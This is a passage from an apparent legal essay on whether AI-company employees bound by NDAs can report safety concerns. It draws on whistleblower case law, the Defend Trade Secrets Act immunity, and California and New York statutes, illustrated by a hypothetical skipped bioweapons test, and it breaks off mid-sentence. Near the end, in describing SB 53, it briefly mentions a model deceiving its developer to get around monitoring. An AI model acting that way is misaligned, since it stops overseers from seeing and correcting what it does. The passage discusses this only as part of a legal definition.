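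The Tenth Circuit ruled for the surveyors in *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* (1972). The leaseholders said they had crossed the boundary by accident, which would make the taking a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. It could have become a crime if they had known and carried on. The judges thought this difference should not decide the case, since the neighbours lost the same oil and gas either way. They also noted that the leaseholders had done nothing about the well after seeing the survey, which may have led Sperry-Sun to suspect that they meant to keep taking the oil and gas. An employee whose company ignored a problem they had raised internally could similarly argue that they had reason to suspect the company would let it continue.

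*Lachman* is useful to safety whistleblowers because the disclosure went to private people and no one had to prove a crime. But those people owned the gas the well was taking, and an Oklahoma statute entitled them to damages for the loss. The potential victims of a dangerous AI model are much harder to identify, and they have no claim until something goes wrong.

### Journalists, the public and the First Amendment

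An employee who takes the same information to a newspaper has much less precedent to rely on, and the factors in section 178 help explain why. If an agency could have acted on a confidential report, a court has less reason to think it must excuse publication to advance the policy. Publication also exposes the company's legitimate secrets to competitors, which strengthens the company's case for enforcing the agreement.

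The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, seldom fills this gap. It restricts the government, not private companies that ask their staff for a promise of silence. A court that enforces such a promise is part of the government, but the Supreme Court largely settled in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that enforcement doesn't violate the First Amendment. It allowed a man to seek damages from newspapers that had named him after promising not to. The Court reasoned that ordinary law about promises applies to everyone, and that people who make a promise have restricted their own speech.

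A government body that buys silence is in a different position. Ashley Overbey alleged that three Baltimore police officers beat and tased her in her home after she called to report a burglary. The city settled for $63,000 on condition that she not discuss the case with the news media. A newspaper then reported that a city lawyer had described her as "hostile", and readers blamed her in the comments. She replied to some of them, and the city kept half the money, which left her with about $11,000 after her lawyer's fee.

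In *Overbey v. The Mayor and City Council of Baltimore* (2019), the Fourth Circuit held the clause void by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the public needs open debate about police misconduct and that the city was using its power to suppress criticism of itself. The majority gave little weight to the city's interests in saving litigation costs and avoiding bad publicity. The city also argued that Overbey should not collect money earmarked for her silence, but the majority found such money hard to distinguish from hush money.

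Judge Quattlebaum dissented. He pointed out that Overbey had a lawyer and that her complaint against the police remained public. He warned that if a general appeal to public debate were enough to defeat a confidentiality agreement, none could stand. A private company would make the same argument with more force, because the majority relied heavily on mistrust of government and distinguished the case from those enforcing promises between private parties.

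Even a government employer can enforce some promises of secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer surrender the earnings from a book he published without the agency's required review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. The Fourth Circuit distinguished that decision because Snepp had received sensitive information only after promising confidentiality. Engineers at AI companies receive sensitive information in much the same way.

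In *Lancaster v. Incorporated Village of Freeport* (2013), New York's highest court upheld a non-disparagement clause in a settlement that former village officials had turned down partly because of the clause. The court rejected the argument that the clause was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. In 2020, a lower New York appeals court relied on that ruling when it considered the agreement that Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign had made its workers sign. It held that a non-disparagement promise between private parties did not improperly intrude on free expression.

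### Vague clauses and unfair ones

The campaign still lost, in part because its agreement was badly drafted. Jessica Denson, who had managed telephone banks for the campaign, sued it for sex discrimination in 2017. The campaign took her to arbitration, accusing her of disclosing confidential information and disparaging the campaign, and the arbitrator ordered her to pay $49,507.64. The New York appeals court cancelled the award because punishing her for going to court violated public policy. It did not rule on whether the clauses were too broad.

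In *Denson v. Donald J. Trump for President, Inc* (2021), the Southern District of New York considered an NDA that had no time limit and listed 35 categories of information, including anything that Trump "insists remain private or confidential". It protected Trump, his relatives and every company that any of them controlled, and Trump alone was affiliated with more than 500. Under New York law, a confidentiality agreement must be reasonable in duration and scope, must protect a legitimate interest, and must not harm the public or burden the employee unreasonably. Judge Gardephe found that the NDA failed every part of this test.

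He also found that the parties had formed no contract on these points, because they could not agree to terms that neither could identify, and Denson had no way of knowing what she had promised not to say. The non-disparagement clause failed for the same reason. Nobody could identify everyone Denson was forbidden to disparage, although judges elsewhere had found the word "disparage" itself clear enough.

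Few employees of AI companies will be able to use this argument. OpenAI's 2024 release protected OpenAI's reputation, not that of several hundred unnamed businesses. An ordinary NDA may list too many kinds of information, but almost any sensible definition of confidential business information would include the fact that a company skipped a test before releasing a model. A vagueness argument is more promising where a clause lets the company decide afterwards what counts as confidential.

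Denson also argued that the agreement was unconscionable, as OpenAI's departing staff could have argued about their exit papers. Courts judge unconscionability as of the signing, so the argument is much weaker for an engineer who had time to read a standard NDA before accepting a well-paid job. That engineer can still raise the public-policy defence, because it depends on how enforcement would affect other people. It can apply even when the contract was fair at signing, as it was in *Lachman*.

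### Keeping the rest of the contract

In *Lachman* the Tenth Circuit excused one disclosure and left the rest of the contract in force. It called Sperry-Sun's duty of confidentiality proper and enforceable, and held only that public policy prevented enforcement of "all of the silence". The surveyors could tell the neighbours about the slanted well, but the decision did not permit them to publish everything else they had learned about it. In *Astra*, employees could speak to the Commission about harassment, but the rest of their settlements stood. The judges expressed no view on whether the company could still stop employees from helping one another bring claims.

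Under section 184 of the Restatement, a court may enforce the rest of an agreement if the unenforceable promise was not an essential part of the exchange and the party seeking enforcement has not engaged in serious misconduct. The court may also narrow a single overbroad clause, which lawyers call "blue-pencilling", if that party obtained the clause in good faith and by fair dealing.

Partial enforcement is sensible in a single case, but it makes overbroad clauses even less risky for the companies that write them. Wilf-Townsend points out in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* (2025) that, unless a particular statute adds a penalty, the only thing that usually happens to an unlawful term is that courts don't enforce it. If a court will also narrow the term and enforce the lawful part, a company can demand total silence and expect to get as much as the law allows.

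The Trump campaign asked the Southern District of New York to narrow the clauses in its agreement. Judge Gardephe declined because he would have had to rewrite them entirely, and because the campaign had repeatedly used them to suppress speech it disliked rather than to protect a legitimate interest in good faith. His ruling covered only Jessica Denson. In October 2023 a judge approved a class settlement that freed everyone who had worked for the 2016 campaign from the agreement, according to *Judge issues victory for Jessica Denson* (2023), a statement by Protect Democracy, which represented her.

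### Relying on the defence before speaking

The main objection to the public-policy defence is a serious one: an employee has to decide whether to speak before any judge has ruled on whether the promise is enforceable. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1992) quoted a legal encyclopedia's conclusion that the meaning of "public policy" is "vague and variable". Disagreements among judges support the objection. In Overbey's case, the trial judge and one appeals judge would have enforced the clause, but two appeals judges would not. The trial court upheld Rumery's promise, the appeals court held it void, and the Supreme Court upheld it by one vote.

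An employee can sometimes ask a court in advance whether she is free to speak. Denson first sought a declaration that she was in March 2018, but she did not get it until March 2021. Someone who knows of an urgent danger cannot wait that long. Denson also had to show a substantial risk that the campaign would act against her, which she could do because it had already pursued her and several others. In 1991 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against General Electric because the man who brought it had spoken extensively to the local press and nobody had punished or threatened him for it. An employee at a company that has never sued a whistleblower could also have trouble showing such a risk.

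A flexible rule, however, can cover situations that no legislature foresaw. No statute gave Sperry-Sun's employees permission to warn the neighbours. If the defence had covered only disclosures listed in a statute, the surveyors would have had to pay damages for telling people that someone was taking their oil. An AI engineer who discovered a skipped test before California passed SB 53 would have been in a similar position.

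The Tenth Circuit also tried to reduce the uncertainty. It reasoned that a person who suspects a crime should not have to choose between letting it go unnoticed and breaking the contract in the hope that somebody eventually proves it. The employee's protection therefore should not depend entirely on how the investigation turns out.

On balance, the objection is strongest when an employee speaks to someone other than the authorities. A lawyer can tell a client with some confidence that American courts will not enforce a promise to hide a suspected crime from the police, and *Astra* provides good support for answering an agency's questions about civil violations. But the lawyer could say little with confidence about how a court would treat an interview with a newspaper.

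### The two versions of the skipped test

In version A of the test engineer's story, the company published a false report about the missing test. If the engineer tells California's Attorney General what happened and the company sues, the public-policy defence should succeed. The managers lied deliberately, the lie broke a statute that the Attorney General enforces, and the NDA would hide that lie. The company loses nothing it paid for and keeps its other secrets. SB 53 punishes the false report with a civil penalty, so the decisions about concealing crimes are not enough to decide the case. But *Astra* also concerned a civil statute, and in *Lachman* a tort was enough.

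The engineer's protection would be less certain if the disclosure went to a legislator. The engineer could argue that lawmakers need such facts to judge whether SB 53 works, much as an agency needs them to enforce it. That argument is reasonable, but it extends *Astra*, because a legislator, unlike an agency, cannot bring a case against the company.

The outside evaluator METR has no power to enforce the law, and the company is not taking anything that belongs to METR. The engineer might argue that a biological weapon threatens everyone, which puts everyone in the position of the Oklahoma neighbours. A judge would probably hesitate to accept this argument, because it would excuse telling anyone.

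If the engineer in version A went to a journalist, they would have one good argument under SB 53. The act requires the company to publish its test results, so the public was entitled to the truth the engineer supplied. The company would answer that a report to the Attorney General could have served the same purpose with less exposure. The engineer's case would be stronger if the story reported only that the test never took place, without technical details or copied documents, since courts consider separately whether an employee took files.

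In version B the company broke no law, so the engineer would have trouble defending even a report to the Attorney General. The court would have no legal misconduct to weigh against the promise of silence, and courts will not infer a "well defined and dominant" policy from the danger alone. The engineer would argue that SB 53's limited protection for reports of catastrophic risk shows that California wants officials to hear about lawful dangers too. The company would reply that the legislature chose which employees and which harms to cover, and that a judge should not extend the list.

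The engineer may not know which version is true when deciding whether to report. Finding out whether the company broke the law could require reading its safety framework, its published report and SB 53 together, and the engineer might have seen only an empty row in a spreadsheet. An engineer who reasonably suspected a violation could cite the *Lachman* court's concern for people who must act on suspicion, even if the Attorney General later concluded that the company had complied. That argument is fairly strong for a confidential report to an official. It would help little if the engineer told a newspaper the story of version B, and a court would probably enforce the promise of silence.

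## Taking documents and revealing trade secrets

An employee who was entitled to report a danger may still owe the company damages for how they obtained the evidence. Suppose the test engineer copies a folder of test records to a personal drive and gives it to California's Attorney General. The public-policy defence may defeat a lawsuit over the report, but the company can still sue over the copying. It would probably claim breach of contract, because confidentiality agreements often forbid staff to remove documents and require them to return everything when they leave. It might also allege conversion, which means wrongfully taking control of someone else's property, and misappropriation of trade secrets, which covers improperly acquiring a secret as well as revealing it. The company could also dismiss the engineer for the copying alone, much as OpenAI alleged that three researchers had mishandled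 information when it fired them in 2026.

### Whole folders or chosen documents

Several of the leading cases arose under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of any money recovered. Mary Cafasso brought such a case against General Dynamics C4 Systems, a military technology company where she was chief scientist. Part of her job was to make sure the company told the Army about inventions it had developed under Army contracts, and she came to believe it was concealing some.

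After learning in 2006 that the company was eliminating her job, Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. She chose folders by file name, without opening individual documents. If something looked relevant, she testified, "I just grabbed the whole folder". The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems, et al* (2009) describes files that went back to 1996 and included messages between the company and its lawyers, apparent trade secrets of Lockheed Martin and Motorola, and a patent application under a national security secrecy order.

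She gave confidential material only to her own lawyers, and the trial judge held that even that disclosure broke her agreement. She had phoned an Army fraud adviser, but he had not asked her to copy anything and she never sent him the files.

In *Mary Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), Cafasso asked the Ninth Circuit to recognise a public-policy exception for people gathering evidence of fraud. The judges saw "some merit" in the idea but did not decide whether to adopt it. They wrote that anyone relying on such an exception would have to justify why removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue a claim. Cafasso could not show this. She had filed her lawsuit before she or her lawyers reviewed the files. She had also told the Army adviser that she feared the company would destroy documents, but she later testified that she was worried only about two databases.

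General Dynamics won on its contract claim, and Cafasso's fraud and retaliation claims failed. The trial court ordered her to pay $300,000 of the company's legal fees. She said this would probably bankrupt her, but in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems, et al* (2011), the same judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona added $64,849.50 for the appeal. The Ninth Circuit covers California, so the test engineer should expect to answer that court's question about necessity.

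Employees who took less have defeated similar claims. Anthony Head had signed a separation agreement requiring him to return company documents to the Kane Company, but he kept an email from January 2000. After he brought a False Claims Act case against Kane, the company sued him over the email in a counterclaim (a claim that a defendant brings against the person suing it). A federal judge held that the claim over the email was void as against public policy, according to an article from the Federal Bar Association (2016). The act required Head to give the government "substantially all material evidence" he possessed, and a duty to return the email to Kane would have conflicted with that. However, in *Head v. The Kane Company et al* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed only part of the counterclaim.

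In 2016 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a counterclaim by LifeWatch, a heart-monitoring company, against the whistleblower Cieszynski. He had taken documents only to report suspected fraud and shared them only with his lawyer and the government, the National Law Review reports. One spreadsheet also covered privately insured patients, who were unrelated to any fraud on the government. The judge excused him for taking it because holding a whistleblower liable for taking more than the bare minimum would "gut the strength and purpose of the public policy exception", according to Loevy & Loevy's *Counterclaim against company worker alleged confidentiality violation*.

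Cieszynski won after taking roughly what his report needed, while Cafasso lost after taking entire folders without knowing what was in them. Their choice of recipient does not explain the different outcomes, since both avoided rivals and the press.

Even an employee who chose which documents to take carefully may have to prove it at some expense. In *Cooley v. ERMI*, a judge in Georgia largely refused to dismiss a company's counterclaims against a whistleblower who had kept confidential documents, according to Morgan Lewis' *Federal Court Rules False Claims Act Whistleblower Must Face Counterclaims* (2024). Epstein Becker Green's *From Whistleblower to Defendant* explains that the contract claim would fail if all the documents she had kept related to the alleged fraud. But the two sides would first have to exchange evidence about each document.

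An employee who makes a safety report under California's SB 53 has a weaker version of Head's argument, because that act does not require anyone to hand over evidence. The False Claims Act itself might apply if an AI company obtained payment from a federal agency by lying about its tests. The employee would then have to identify a false claim for payment or something similar, which Cafasso never did.

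### Dismissal for copying

Kathleen Niswander, an insurance claims adjuster who worked from home, had joined a class action accusing her employer of discriminating against women. Her lawyers asked for any documents that might help. She had none that supported the claim of unequal pay, but she sent the lawyers emails about her own performance and claim files containing policyholders' personal information. The claim files showed no misconduct, but she wanted to use them to jog her memory of times when she believed her supervisor had retaliated against her. The company found out and fired her.

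The Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008) set out six factors for deciding whether an employee acted reasonably in handing over confidential documents:

1. how the employee obtained them;
2. who received them;
3. what they contained, including how sensitive they were and how relevant to the employee's claim;
4. why the employee handed them over, for example in answer to a formal request in a lawsuit;
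5. how far the employer's privacy policy reached;
6. whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Niswander lost, so the insurer could lawfully fire her over the documents. Sending them to her lawyers counted slightly in her favour, but they were irrelevant to the pay claim and she could have written notes about the incidents instead. The insurer had also sued her for conversion, but it lost that claim in the trial court and did not appeal, so it could not make her pay for taking the documents.

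The first factor often depends on whether the employee went looking for the documents. The Sixth Circuit contrasted two earlier cases. A Monsanto employee found files on his work computer that seemed to reveal a plan to remove older managers. He gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them, and an appeals court let his retaliation claim continue. An employee of McDonnell Douglas lost his case after he searched his supervisor's office on the night he was denied a promotion, copied a file marked as personal and sensitive, and showed it to a colleague. A test engineer who notices an empty row in a spreadsheet while doing their job resembles the Monsanto employee, but would lose much of that advantage by then searching a manager's folders for an explanation. Niswander had all her documents at home for work, and the judges still counted it against her that she had searched them for evidence.

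The New Jersey Supreme Court was more generous to Joyce Quinlan, a human resources director at Curtiss-Wright who believed the company had promoted a less qualified man over her. She copied more than 1,800 confidential documents and gave them to her lawyers, who used one of them, the man's performance appraisal, while questioning a witness under oath. According to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim*, the court held in 2010 that the law protected the lawyers' use of the appraisal, which was directly relevant to whether the man had deserved the job, but not her copying of the documents. The court reinstated a jury's verdict that Curtiss-Wright had retaliated against her.

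Quinlan's victory is hard for other employees to rely on. Her lawyers could use the appraisal only because she had taken it, and the company could have lawfully fired her if the taking had been its real reason. In 2015 the same court allowed a criminal case to proceed against Saavedra, an education board employee who had taken documents for her own lawsuit against the board. HRMA-NJ's *New Jersey Supreme Court’s Saavedra Decision Serves as Warning to Employees* (2015) points out that one of the charges, theft, can also apply to private employees. Littler's *Quinlan Revisited* (2015) quotes the court's explanation that its ruling in Quinlan's case "did not endorse self-help as an alternative to the legal process".

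### The federal immunity for trade secrets

Congress made a more definite rule for trade secrets in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Act amended that part of the federal criminal code to give immunity from both criminal and civil liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law" for a disclosure that meets several conditions.

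The employee must make the disclosure in confidence. An engineer who gives records privately to an investigator in the Attorney General's office should meet this condition, but one who reads them aloud at a public hearing would not.

The recipient must be an attorney or a federal, state or local government official, and the information may reach the official "either directly or indirectly". Until Congress changed the law in 2016, it protected only reports to government bodies with lawful authority over the violation. A member of Congress now probably qualifies, despite having no power to prosecute the company. The attorney can be the employee's own, so the engineer can get legal advice on the records before deciding whether to report anything.

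Under the U.S. Code, the employee must also act "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The suspicion can turn out to be wrong. In version A, the engineer suspects that the company violated SB 53 by publishing a false report. In version B, the company complied with the law, but an engineer who did not know that could take the records to a lawyer to find out whether skipping the test had violated the company's published safety framework. The immunity should cover that conversation even if the lawyer finds no violation. It would not cover an engineer who also hoped to impress a competitor with the records.

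An employee may also include a trade secret in a complaint or another court document if they file it under seal, so that the public cannot read it. The single-purpose requirement does not apply to these filings. Someone who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may show the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as they file any document containing it under seal and do not otherwise disclose it without a court order.

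### What the immunity leaves out

The immunity does not cover giving a trade secret to a newspaper, because a journalist is not an official and is usually not an attorney. It also does not cover giving one to METR for its own use. If the engineer asked METR to forward a record confidentially to the Attorney General, they could argue that this was an indirect disclosure to an official, but the argument would be weaker if METR also used the record in its own research. Foreign regulators fall outside the natural meaning of "Federal, State, or local".

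The immunity also does not help an employee who knows that a danger is lawful. An engineer who fully understood version B would have no suspected violation to report, however dangerous the model. (European Union law has a wider exception for revealing misconduct in the public interest.)

Claims for breach of contract are a larger gap, because the immunity covers only liability under trade secret law. The judgment against Cafasso was for breach of contract, so the immunity would not by its terms have protected her even if it had existed in 2006. Many safety reports contain no trade secrets. An ordinary NDA applies to the bare fact that a company skipped a test, even though trade secret law may never apply to it.

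An employee could answer that Congress has declared a public policy in favour of confidential reports to officials, so a court should not let a company use contract law to punish those reports. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, supports part of this argument in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), where he writes that Congress was responding to the misuse of NDAs to discourage reports of illegal activity. The argument is good when a report meets every condition of the immunity, but it has to contend with the fact that Congress could have mentioned contracts and did not.

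The immunity covers disclosing a secret, but under the statute it does not excuse other unlawful acts, such as accessing material without authorisation. An engineer who borrowed a colleague's password to open a restricted folder could face a claim over the access even if the engineer disclosed the contents only to the Attorney General.

### Unum v. Loftus and later rulings

The first reported decision on the immunity went against the employee. In September 2016, lawyers for Unum, an insurance company, interviewed Timothy Loftus, a director of disability benefits, for an internal investigation into claims practices. Over the next week, surveillance cameras recorded him leaving the office with boxes, a briefcase and shopping bags full of documents. He gave documents to his lawyer, who kept copies and refused to return them. Loftus did not deny that the documents contained trade secrets, but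 he asked the court to dismiss Unum's lawsuit because he had disclosed them only to an attorney.

In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's trade secret claim. He treated whistleblower immunity as an affirmative defence, which the defendant must establish with facts. He did not yet know which documents Loftus had taken, whether Loftus's lawyer had received all of them, or whether Loftus planned to use them for anything else. Loftus had not filed a whistleblower case that might have answered those questions.

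The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court, destroy their copies and give nothing to any third party without permission. He based this order on conversion alone. He reasoned that the files contained private health information about Unum's customers and that Loftus could request documents later if he sued.

Menell argues that the ruling defeated the purpose of the immunity, which was to spare whistleblowers the cost of a trade secret lawsuit, not just to help them win one. Under the judge's approach, a company can force an employee into litigation by questioning their motives. The ban on giving documents to third parties presumably also covered the government. Menell would have courts dismiss the trade secret claims once the employee swore that they had disclosed the secrets only to an official or a lawyer for a permitted purpose, unless the company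 produced concrete evidence that this was false.

Menell's proposal fits the word "immunity" better than the judge's ruling does, and it would make the protection much more useful to someone deciding whether to see a lawyer. But the statute does not set out that procedure, and a court needs some way to test whether the employee acted "solely" to report a violation. His approach would not necessarily have let Loftus keep the papers either, because Unum could still have pursued its conversion claim, if necessary in a state court.

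Later judges have sometimes applied the immunity at the start of a case. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a trade secret claim against a former employee who had given documents to her lawyer for a discrimination case. In *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (2021), a judge in Ohio dismissed one against a consulting firm's former employee who had taken documents to a lawyer in order to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Both employees could point to a specific case or report that explained why the lawyer had the documents, which Loftus could not. These are trial court decisions and do not bind other judges, so an engineer has good reason to keep a record of what they gave, to whom, and why.

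### The notice in the contract

An employer must describe the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. The contract may instead refer to a policy document that the employer has given the employee and that explains how to report suspected violations. The rule applies to contracts signed or updated after 11 May 2016, and it also covers contractors and consultants.

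An employer that omits the notice cannot recover its legal fees or exemplary damages from that employee in a federal trade secret case. Exemplary damages punish wilful and malicious theft and can reach twice the ordinary damages. If a court valued the company's loss at $1 million, omitting the notice could therefore cost the company up to $2 million plus legal fees.

The NDA remains valid without the notice, and the company can still seek ordinary damages or an injunction. It can also recover fees on other grounds. The fees in Cafasso related to a contract claim under Arizona law, so omitting the notice would not have affected them. A company that mainly wants to keep employees quiet therefore loses little by leaving the notice out, even though a worried employee might learn from it that they can safely show a document to a lawyer.

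### Evaluation results, messages, weights and security flaws

The engineer might have a spreadsheet of evaluation results in which the row for the skipped biological weapons test is empty. A copy of that page is closely relevant to a report about the missing test and contains few technical secrets. If the spreadsheet also contains the test questions and the model's answers, the engineer should leave those out. Notes of the file's name, its location and the date might be enough without a copy, and the *Niswander* judges would ask an engineer who copied the page why they had not relied on such notes.

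In version A, a message reading "we never ran it, mark it complete" would be strong evidence that the managers knew their report was false, which a spreadsheet could not prove. The message would probably have no value to a competitor, and if a manager sent it to the engineer in the ordinary course of work, the engineer also acquired it innocently. If the engineer kept only that message, it would be more like Head's email than Cafasso's folders. The engineer should be more careful with messages to or from the company's lawyers, because the company may have a legal right to keep them confidential even from a court.

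Model weights are almost never necessary to a report. An agency could not tell from them whether a company ran a test, and if it needed to examine the model, it could demand access from the company. Copying the weights would therefore be very hard to defend as "reasonably necessary". The engineer's copy would also be dangerous, because anyone who stole it could run the model without the company's monitoring and train away its safeguards, and the company could not undo the theft. The federal immunity makes no exception for weights, so it could in principle cover a confidential disclosure of them to an official, but it would not excuse unauthorised access or a breach of contract.

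The engineer could repeat a description of an unfixed security flaw from memory, since it may be only a paragraph long. Suppose the engineer learns that outsiders can use a flaw in the company's servers to download the weights, and that managers have ignored it for months. The public may have a strong interest in knowing about the neglect, but the steps for using the flaw would help an attacker immediately and would remain dangerous until the company fixed it. The engineer can tell an official that the flaw exists, what it exposes and how long the company has known about it, and provide the technical steps separately through a secure channel if the official needs them.

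Secrecy is most justified for weights and unfixed flaws because a recipient can use them directly to cause harm, whereas an empty row or a manager's message mainly shows how the company behaved. A judge would therefore have good reason to enforce an NDA against someone who published weights or attack instructions. Once the company has fixed a flaw, there is much less reason to keep its description secret, and an NDA that still stopped the engineer from mentioning it to a regulator would mostly protect the company from embarrassment.

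## Statutes that override the contract for AI employees

An employee who relies on the public-policy defence learns whether it works only when a judge rules on it, after the report has been made. A whistleblower statute can settle most of that question beforehand by specifying who may report, what they may report and whom they may tell. A report that meets those terms is a protected disclosure. The judge does not have to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in the report, because the legislature has already done so.

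Most of these statutes can protect an employee who is wrong about the facts, because they require a reasonable belief, which means that someone with the same information could sensibly have reached the same conclusion. Suppose the test engineer reports that nobody ran the dangerous-capability test, but another team had run it and forgotten to record the result. The statute would still protect the report if the records gave the engineer good reason to think the test had never happened.

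A ban on retaliation does not clearly stop the company from suing over the NDA, so a good statute adds an anti-waiver provision. LawAI recommends the wording of a federal law on securities fraud, under which employees' rights "may not be waived by any agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". A company that sued over a report protected by such a law would be asking the court to enforce a waiver that the law forbids. The provision would not help anyone outside the statute's definitions.

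Those definitions can decide most cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a securities law, originally protected employees of publicly traded companies. The legislators who wrote it protested that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026). Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

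### Why most statutes require a violation of law

No federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as railways and food processing, but not for AI. Some of these laws protect employees who report hazards that break no rule. State laws offer some protection, but usually only to people who report a suspected violation.

That requirement follows from the purpose of such laws. LawAI explains that the public's interest in enforcing the law justifies some interference with freedom of contract. If nobody has broken a law, that justification is missing, and there may be no agency with power to act on the report. Requiring a violation also gives a judge a definite standard for assessing the report, whereas experts can argue for years about whether a product is dangerous. But legislatures write safety rules slowly, so some of the worst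 dangers in a new industry may be lawful.

California Labor Code section 1102.5, which FindLaw reproduces, protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. They may tell a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. They may also testify before a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. The protection applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, so it can cover an engineer whose work is to report test results. An employer that retaliates can owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 on top of other remedies.

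The statute is weaker on contracts because it forbids an employer to adopt or enforce a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents these reports but does not mention agreements. LawAI thought that similar wording in an early draft of SB 53 probably would not cover an individual NDA that did not result from a broader company policy. An employee could reasonably argue that a standard NDA, which everyone signs, is in effect a policy. That argument would be harder to make about a separation agreement negotiated with one person.

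Section 1102.5 also does not apply to policies that protect trade secret information, or to action against employees who violate those policies. This exception should not apply to an engineer who reports only that a test never took place, but it might apply to one who attaches the test questions.

In version A of the engineer's story, the company published a false safety report, which violates SB 53, so Section 1102.5 protects an engineer who tells California's Attorney General about it. In version B the company broke no law, so Section 1102.5 would protect only an engineer who reasonably but wrongly suspected a violation. That protection would probably last only until a lawyer read the company's safety framework and found no promise to run the test.

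Every new safety law widens what section 1102.5 protects. Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the engineer in version A would have needed to find another law that the false report broke, such as a general law against deceiving consumers or investors.

### New York's danger standard

New York requires less. Its Labor Law section 740, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who reasonably believes that a practice either violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An older version, which Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740* reproduces, generally required a violation that also created such a danger. Illinois has a standard like New York's current one, according to LawAI.

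Suppose the engineer in version B works in the company's New York office. The danger they report would have to be specific, though they would not have to identify a broken law or predict how many people would die. A general worry that companies release untested models would probably not be enough. The engineer's case would be much stronger if the new model had outperformed its predecessor on related biology tasks and the predecessor had nearly failed the weapons test.

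Section 740 covers former employees and individual contractors. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow the company a reasonable time to correct the problem. The employee can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that a supervisor would conceal the evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The last exception would fit an engineer whose own manager decided to leave out the test.

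The statute has no anti-waiver provision for NDAs. It forbids an employer to "discharge, threaten, penalize, or in any other manner discriminate against" a current or former employee, and the engineer could argue that a lawsuit over the report is a penalty. The company would answer that the statute's examples mostly concern jobs and future employment, not contract claims. If the company won that point, the engineer would have to fall back on the public-policy defence. That defence would be stronger than a colleague's in California, because New York's legislature has declared that it wants officials to hear about dangers that break no law.

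New York also has a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. City & State (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened the final negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. Whistleblower protections are one of SB 53's main features, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits them, although earlier drafts included them.

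Sources conflict on whether New York's RAISE Act protects employees who report safety concerns. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists such protections in its account of the amendments that became law on 27 March 2026. MultiState's account is more specific because it compares the act with its drafts, but it describes the law before those amendments. An employee in New York is safer relying on section 740, which applies in either case. RAISE will still help by creating duties that a company can violate, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

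### SB 53's ban on contracts

SB 53 bans contracts that block safety reports, but the ban protects only a small group, whom AGORA's copy of the act calls "covered employees". The act also protects them from retaliation. The ban also covers enforcing such contracts, so a company cannot use an NDA signed in 2024 to stop a report that the act protects in 2026.

A separate sentence forbids developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports under section 1102.5. This closes much of the gap in that statute for new contracts. Its effect on older contracts is less certain because it does not mention enforcement.

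A covered employee is responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include injuries or losses after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and injuries after developers lose control of a model. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The test engineer probably qualifies, because the job is to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A programmer who maintains the results database and notices the empty row probably does not. SB 53 preserves the programmer's right to report version A under section 1102.5, but neither statute would protect the programmer for reporting version B.

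The legislature changed these terms before passing the bill. The draft that LawAI reviewed covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and it set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. The final act covers only employees, but it lowers the threshold to more than 50 and adds the word "contract". It does not mention former employees. Courts must interpret the act liberally, so a judge might include someone who reports after resigning, but New York's statute explicitly names former employees. The omission could matter a great deal to people in the position of the staff who left OpenAI in 2024.

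Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the issue. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of AI safety incidents from companies and the public. An employee who suspects a violation could still report it to that office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency.

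The information can concern a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, in which case no threshold of harm applies. That covers version A. Otherwise, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

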